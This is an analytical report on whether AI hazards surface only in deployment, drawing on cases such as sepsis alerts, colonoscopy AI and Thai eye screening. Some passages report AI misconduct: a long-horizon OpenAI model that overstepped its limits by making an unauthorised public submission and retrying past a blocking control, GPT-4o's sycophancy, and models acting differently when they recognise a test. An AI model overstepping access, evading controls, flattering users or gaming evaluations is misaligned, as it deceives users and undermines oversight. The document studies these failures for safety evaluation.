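Some failures that people attribute to context are failures of testing. The New York chatbot may be one example, since a few lawyers with a list of questions could probably have found its errors before launch. Another may be the crash of a Cruise robotaxi into an articulated bus. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the workshop that Cruise had expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on such buses. Testing the cars with a rented bus on a test track might have revealed the problem.

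A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, which Dobbe recounts, gives mixed support for auditing in the place of use. The car was driving on Autopilot and did not brake when a truck crossed the highway. US investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing truck, a limitation that laboratory tests can find. They also found that the design allowed the driver to rely too heavily on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods. Discovering this requires watching drivers over many hours, though a controlled study could do so before the car goes on sale.

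A similar dispute concerns how far the system-safety premise goes. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but says that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and at other times in the system or the place of use. The reply seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for field audits, because Leveson's premise does not imply that every part is equally good or that improving one is pointless.

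Weidinger and colleagues concede most of the objection in their 2025 paper. Measuring performance in the real world "does not mean waiting until risks manifest", they write, because risks are easier to deal with when detected early. But they point out that some harms, such as a drug's unexpected side effects, are nearly impossible to anticipate before release because they come from complex interactions at the point of use. A general-purpose AI system has an enormous number of possible users, tasks and workplaces. Developers can start with the highest-risk uses, as the 2023 paper recommends, but cannot test every use. The objection therefore holds for some popular examples of hazards in context, but is weaker against hazards that develop as people change their habits or managers change the staffing.

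An audit's findings in one place may not hold in another. Cummings concluded from the Cruise case that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another, and the same caution applies to audits. An audit of one radiology department might find that 3% of scans wait longer than a week, while another hospital with more staff could have no such delays. Holstein accepts the problem and suggests using larger quantitative studies to check whether local observations hold at scale. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal effects on the workforce or democracy.

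An explanation of how the harm arises is more likely than its measured rate to apply at other sites. Any department that reads scans strictly by rank and has a permanent backlog can check its oldest unread scan, whatever the first hospital's percentage was. Pooling reports from many sites also helps. Weidinger and colleagues describe how failures linked to race, recorded in a US database of medical-device incidents, informed guidance on whom to include in later trials.

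The most serious objection is that a field audit may find a hazard only after it has hurt someone. Reports to a US database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and the authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. By then some patients had fallen ill. Bogen described this trade-off between early influence and later knowledge, which Weidinger and colleagues call Collingridge's dilemma in the 2023 paper. The dilemma is somewhat less severe for software because developers can update it after release.

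Supporters of field audits reply that organisations should evaluate at several points and release systems in stages, so that fewer people are exposed when a hazard appears. They also want any organisation that deploys AI to be able to suspend it until someone resolves the concern. The hospital could rank the scans from one machine for a month and check each week for the oldest unread one. This works well when harm builds up slowly and an early case gives warning of later ones, but for a model that could help with a single catastrophic attack, supporters of field audits still have to rely on tests before release.

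## Hazards that appear only in use

A hazard said to appear only in use may be one that nobody could have found earlier, or just one that nobody paid to look for. One way to tell is to ask whether the facts that produce the hazard exist before release. The patients of a small rural hospital exist before a sepsis alert is introduced there, so the developer could pay to include them in the tests, but the test data could not include a new virus that first appears the following winter.

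Seven mechanisms can hide a hazard from earlier tests. The ward examples are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | What the earlier test lacks | On a ward with a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The data of this place, or of next year | A new laboratory machine gives slightly higher readings |
| Unforeseen users | The requests and the trust of real people | A doctor treats the absence of a warning as proof of health |
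| Fit with the workplace | Other tasks, alarms and shift changes | A warning arrives as the day nurse goes home |
| Slow change in people | Months of habit | New nurses never learn to spot sepsis themselves |
| Feedback | Later data that the system has influenced | Early treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms |
| Interaction | Other systems and agents | Two alerts respond to the same patient and staff count them as independent |
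| Rarity | Enough trials | One patient in 50,000 triggers a software fault |

One failure can involve several of these at once.

### Data from another place or another year

Developers can find a difference between places before release, but doing so is expensive. The developer can buy records from the rural hospital and test the model on them. The hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the system processes live data while its outputs stay hidden from the staff. This would reveal poor risk estimates but not how nurses respond to warnings, because they would not see any.

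Changes over time are harder to test for in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that data from a beta test (a trial release to a limited group) can partly correct for differences between test data and real use, but cannot account for later changes. Testers can simulate some of these, for instance by raising every temperature by half a degree or deleting a blood test. This shows how fragile the model is, but not which changes will happen. The hospital still has to notice a change when it happens, which is also difficult.

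### What users ask for and what they trust

People use AI systems in ways the developer did not plan. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example. They add that an auditor then has to decide which uses are "within reason" and so count against the system. Average scores can also hide the problem, since teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing software place very different demands on a model.

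Hazards can also arise from how much people trust an AI system, apart from what they ask it to do. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a medical review, describes doctors who accept wrong advice from an AI system and doctors who dismiss correct alerts. Both tendencies lower the combined accuracy of doctor and system, often below what the system achieves alone. Researchers can study either tendency in a laboratory with realistic cases, so much of this hazard can be found before release, although the studies are expensive. Unforeseen uses are harder to test for in advance, because people may invent them only once they have the system.

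### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through the company's tests.

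The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

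Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, to compare their reactions with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the new version.

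OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public complaints. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

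Testers had partly noticed the sycophancy before the full release, and a set of prompts in which users state a wrong or reckless view and ask for agreement would probably have exposed it. OpenAI later added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block launches over such behaviour even when the metrics look good.

The A/B test is a problem for supporters of field audits, because it took place in real use and its result was misleading. OpenAI measured which responses users liked, and users liked flattery. The same preference had already helped to distort the training, so the test was especially unlikely to detect the resulting fault. OpenAI's first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, was that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Relying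 on a flattering adviser for months may harm a person in ways that ratings of single answers don't record. This harm would have taken much longer to find, whether before or after release.

### Fit with the workplace

Alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore warnings after too many false ones, arises partly because a condition can be much rarer in use than in testing. Suppose a developer tests the sepsis alert on 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without. It warns about 80 of the first group and 5 of the second, so 94% of its warnings are correct. On the ward, perhaps 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. The same model, with the same error rates, catches 16 of them and wrongly warns about 49 of the other 980, so about three in four of its warnings are false.

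Anyone who knows how common sepsis is on the ward can do this calculation before release, but it does not show when nurses will stop reading the warnings. That depends on how many other alarms they hear and how long each takes to check. In a Norwegian trial of AI for colonoscopy, some doctors found the system's sound signal especially disturbing but did not mind the box it drew on the screen. Trying a system with a few users easily reveals such reactions, which are hard to guess otherwise.

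Handovers can also leave warnings unanswered. If a warning appears five minutes before the shift changes, the day nurse may leave it for the night nurse, who assumes someone has already dealt with it. A test with one nurse and one patient has no shift change. A simulated ward with two teams could include one, but it would be expensive, and its designers would have to think of including a handover.

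Often nobody has the job of studying the workplace where a model will be used. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024), people who build and manage models in the financial industry mapped the steps that bring a model into use. The map runs from experiments through deployment to operation, and concentrates on hardware, software, inputs and outputs. Dobbe and Wolters object that it leaves out the people, decision rules and institutions around the model. All of their cases relied on the same outside company for these practices, so other firms may do better. But if the usual process has no step for studying the workplace, many hazards caused by a model's poor fit with it will surface only in use, even though a few days of observation could have revealed them earlier.

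### Slow change in people

Laboratory sessions usually last hours, which is too short to show changes in habits and skills that take weeks or years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

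In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the study could measure how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

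The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it.

In the later period, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial comparing assisted and unassisted examinations in those months would therefore have favoured AI, although both rates were below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. This matters for trial design, but the evidence here is weak, because the difference between assisted examinations and those from before the introduction was not statistically significant after adjustment.

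The study has serious limits, most of which the researchers list themselves:

- It compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop.
- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.
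- The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.
- The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The patient mix does not explain the result easily, since the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

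The nearest thing to a replication did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal, which was no different from the starting rate after adjustment.

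The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the system is gone. Their study also used a different AI system and a different measure, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could mask a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal, which seems about right.

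Whether or not this effect is real, finding one like it takes months of ordinary work with the system. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without exposure to AI, in random order. A developer could fund such a trial before selling the product widely, but the doctors would still be treating real patients with it, so the trial would be a small deployment.

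### Outputs that return as data

Suppose a sepsis alert works: it warns early, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then contains a warning and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. If the developer trains the next version on such records, the model learns to rate similar patients as lower risk, even though the alert helped them. Dobbe's example of predictive policing, in which arrests become data for the next model, works similarly. The GPT-4o ratings are a milder case, because users' reactions to earlier answers shaped the model's later ones.

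A developer can foresee a loop like this before release by working through the logic, and can sometimes prevent it, for instance by excluding treated patients from the new data. But the developer usually can't tell how strong the loop will be, because a simulation needs figures for how often doctors act on the warnings and how well the treatment works, and both are guesses until the system is in use.

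### Other systems, and OpenAI's long-horizon model

A company with 50 AI systems has 1,225 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or combinations with the systems of its customers and suppliers. It can test the important pairs, but it cannot test its systems with one that another company will release next year, or with a current one whose owner will not give it access.

OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model, which it built to work on its own for very long periods, gives a small example of such a hazard. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model made one despite restrictions that should have prevented outside access, whereas earlier models had given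 up at that point.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record entries cited the method, including one by the model Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. One model's unauthorised act thus soon became an input to another model. Nobody was hurt and the method was useful, but a harmful file could have spread the same way.

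In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. It kept trying after a control blocked its first attempt, although its own comments showed that it understood the control's purpose. OpenAI says that each step could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods and had missed this behaviour.

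OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can halt it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

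These are the company's own judgements, without counts or rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model misbehaved before or after. The case is good evidence that internal use can reveal failures that a respectable set of tests has missed, but weaker evidence that only use could have revealed them. The contest submission and the Hugging Face incident of the same month both happened during evaluations, and OpenAI was able to write tests for the failures once it had seen them. Test tasks that ran for days, with someone reading through the results, might have found some of the failures earlier.

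### Rare failures

Some hazards stay hidden only because they are rare. If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n passes is the p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

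A developer who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1%. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell from these trials. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

The classic application is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

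That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars do sometimes kill people, testers need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate this means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the 3/n rule, that record could not exclude a death rate more than 200 times the human one. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to exclude an injury rate above the human one.

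One criticism is that the calculation considers only the miles driven. In a message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already had. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

#### Forecasting from small samples

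To get more information from each trial, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer. They call this the query's elicitation probability. The usual test, in which a tester sends a query and records a pass if the answer is safe, can miss a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Even smaller probabilities matter when a model receives many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

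The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, these points lie close to a straight line.
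3. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and read off the score, which gives the probability to expect from the worst query in 100,000.

In the main test, the team had a model write many queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the team used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Still, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the misses must have been very large.

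This is a substantial improvement on counting passes, and it weakens the claim that rare failures can be found only in use, but its assumptions limit how far it does so. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the later ones, which was true in these experiments because the team drew both from the same pool. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. The line is fitted to ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. For most of the experiments, the team used convenient stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of a particular key word. Someone must also name the harmful behaviour beforehand, which nobody had done for GPT-4o's flattery.

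*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate a very small probability of harmful output for a given query with less computation. The method steers a model towards the harmful behaviour so that it occurs more often, then corrects the estimate for the steering. It does not predict which queries people will send.

### Which hazards need deployment

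None of the three cases clearly shows a hazard that nobody could have found before release. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery. It could probably have found some of the long-horizon model's failures with longer tests, and the Polish result may not be a lasting effect. With enough money and imagination, testers could also find problems with local data, known habits of trust, alarm overload and rare failures in a familiar kind of input before release.

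The hazards that can be found only in deployment are those that the release helps to create or that depend on future conditions nobody can sample. People invent new uses because they have the system, attackers adapt to its refusals, its outputs alter the next round of data, and other companies' agents respond to it. Diseases, equipment and customs also change after the last test. Slow changes in users' skills belong in this group for practical purposes, because observing them requires letting people do real work with the system for months.

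Cost still matters a great deal, because it will stop a developer from studying 1,000 hospitals before release, even if such a study is possible in principle. Supporters of field audits recommend staged release, but it helps only if the hazard appears quickly and someone measures the right thing. OpenAI had a small group of users try the flattering version of GPT-4o, and launched it partly because they liked it.

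## Whether laboratory results predict results in use

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it, so the case doesn't show how well a test predicts the things it does measure. Finding that out requires measuring the same thing before release and again in use. Some of the best-documented attempts are in medicine, because patient records show what happened afterwards.

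### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis alert much like the hypothetical one. Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 several times an hour.

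Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have helped few patients whom staff had overlooked.

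Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The two teams had therefore measured different things. Singh considered Epic's measure less useful to a hospital, though he did not think Epic had analyzed its data incorrectly. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would not improve the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

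Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the result depends on when the counting stops. They scored the first version in three ways on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan centre:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
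| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. But the model did no better than chance in the last row, which is closest to what a nurse needs from a warning.

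Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Epic's validation at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed it through 227,091 encounters in live use at four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, still running in the background on the same patients, reached only 0.65 to 0.84. This time the developer's figure was a good guide to the overall result, but it was less help to any one hospital:

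| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The two health systems with the lowest AUROC are large referral centres with more complicated patients. That fits an earlier study of the model's first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

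The last column matters because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the AUROC therefore excludes nearly a third of the sepsis cases.

The alerts could also have influenced the sepsis labels used to judge the model. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a warning may prompt those orders. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so a large effect seems unlikely.

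The same model can get very different results on the same patients depending on whether researchers count by patient or by individual prediction. For the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently, without local fine-tuning, over 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted by patient, with about six false alerts for each true one, and 0.62 when they counted by prediction, with about 24.

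Counting by patient favors the model in two ways. For someone who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms on earlier days. People without sepsis usually go home within hours, so they have little time to set off a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the alert for eight hours after each warning, a common remedy for alert fatigue. The AUROC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. The size of the drop depends on the method, though. Wong's team also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

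### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Specialists can detect it in photographs of the eye, but Thailand has few of these specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google developed a model that could give a result in ten minutes. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the model was 90% accurate in the laboratory.

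Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the system required photographs of a quality that clinics with few resources could not always produce. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, and that poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted routines affected screening.

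A larger study complicates press reports from the time that the model worked in the laboratory but failed in use. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease, almost the same as the specialists. Google helped fund the study, and retina specialists decided the final diagnoses.

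So the laboratory tests had predicted the model's accuracy fairly well, but not how many photographs the system would be unable to use. Suppose 100 people with sight-threatening disease come to a clinic and the system cannot read the photographs of 20. It detects the disease in 91% of the other 80, or about 73 people, and the clinic refers the 20 to a specialist as a precaution. If everyone with a positive result goes but only half of those 20 do, 83 people reach the specialist. If all the photographs had been readable, 91 people would have reached the specialist with the same model accuracy.

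A developer could have found the problem by photographing patients in a few ordinary clinics before launch, but regulators gave it little reason to. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* noted that approval rules in the US and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that the tool has since screened more than 200,000 patients and that training data should reflect the varied image quality of real clinics. The number of screenings shows that clinics can use the tool, but not how many people have kept their sight because of it.

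### Adding the user

Tests of a language model often leave out the people who will use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and others to use whatever they normally would. Tested alone, the chatbots identified the medical problem with 95% accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When volunteers used the chatbots, the results were worse than with a Google search.

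Science News attributes the difference to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. In a test of the model alone, the prompt contains the whole scenario, but a person with a severe headache might mention the pain and leave out the stiff neck that makes it an emergency. The study used invented cases rather than real patients, so it was also a laboratory study. Developers can therefore find this kind of gap before release if they recruit users.

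An opinion article in BMJ Future Health (2026) raises another weakness of invented cases. They usually have a right answer, whereas real patients often have symptoms that point to several illnesses. The article discusses a study in which only 43% of the advice about what to do next was correct, and chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms might be.

Even a small change to a laboratory test can affect the results. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote medical exam questions so that the correct answer was "None of the above". Leading models' scores dropped sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%. If a model's score doesn't hold up on a slightly different exam, it is unlikely to predict how well the model will perform in a clinic.

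### Real records without a live clinic

Normand and colleagues' own study falls between a laboratory test and a field audit. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, used the records of real patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) to review their medicines for safety problems and propose what to do, but no doctor acted on its output. The team drew the patients from a database of more than two million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside and deliberately included many complicated cases. An experienced clinician then judged the model's answers for 277 patients.

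The results depended on how much the clinician asked of the model:

- It raised a concern about every patient who had a problem (sensitivity of 100%, 95% confidence interval 98.2 to 100).
- It correctly raised no concern for 83.1% of those without one.
- It got all the problems and the proposed action right for only 46.9% of patients.

A test that asked only whether a patient had a problem would have made the model look almost ready for use. The team found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types:

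1. too much confidence when the situation was uncertain;
2. applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient;
3. misunderstanding how health care works in practice;
4. factual errors;
5. losing sight of the process of care, which the team calls "process blindness".

Failures to reason about context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. A medical exam mostly tests factual knowledge, so it would have missed most of these failures. The other models the team tried had similar faults.

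Normand and colleagues had first hoped to take the ground truth from the records. But doctors changed patients' medicines about equally often after reviews that had recorded a problem (30.8%) and after reviews that had found none (30.2%). The records could not show which patients needed a change, so the study relied on one clinician's judgement. That clinician saw the model's answers while judging them, which may have made agreement more likely. The clinician and the model both worked from coded entries without doctors' written notes, which may have contained some of the missing context. The records alone also can't show whether a general practitioner who knew the patient would have corrected many of the errors or accepted them because the rest of the review looked sound.

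### Penda Health in Kenya

The 2025 study of Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, included practising clinicians. Penda built a "safety net" on GPT-4o that checked a clinician's work during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. According to a summary by Normand's team, the study compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Those with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

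GPT-4o's benchmark score gave little reason to expect that it would be useful as a safety net for clinicians. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations graded by doctors, it scored 32%, compared with 60% for the later model o3. But a chatbot has to give a complete answer, while a safety net only has to notice some of what a clinician has missed, and the clinician can ignore a bad suggestion. Laboratory results can therefore underestimate a system's value as well as overestimate it.

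The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, clinicians often left its serious warnings unresolved. The difference in errors between clinicians with and without the tool emerged after managers began to coach staff and track their responses. An evaluation in the first few weeks could have concluded that the tool did not work, and so might a clinic that used the same software without the coaching. Patients in the two groups reported only slightly different results, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence of fewer errors is much stronger than the evidence of better health.

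### Amsterdam's welfare model

Fairness results from testing can also fail to hold in use. Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. On past cases, an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the imbalance. But when the city tried the model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants and women more often than men, and the city abandoned it.

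The adjustment had made error rates similar for one set of past applicants. Those rates depend on the applicants as well as the model, so they can diverge again when different people apply. Past investigations are also a poor sample of applicants, because they mostly concern people caseworkers had reason to suspect. If a group is small, a few wrong flags can make its treatment look better or worse than it is. More test cases would help with this last problem but not the first two. Unlike many organisations, Amsterdam ran a limited pilot with the fairness measure already chosen, so it found the imbalance before the model went into routine use.

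### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if something in the prompt indicates that it is being tested, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat or a company that does not exist, whereas a sepsis model calculates the same score for the same data whether or not anyone is testing it.

Researchers can measure this evaluation awareness by showing a model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones, asking which are which, and calculating an AUROC, as for sepsis. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models did this much better than chance, though not as well as people. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. A third method is to suppress the internal activity that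 accompanies such recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

Only the last method provides direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour. A model that correctly labels a transcript as a test when asked may not make that judgement while working on a task. Remarks in its reasoning are somewhat better evidence, but a model can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway.

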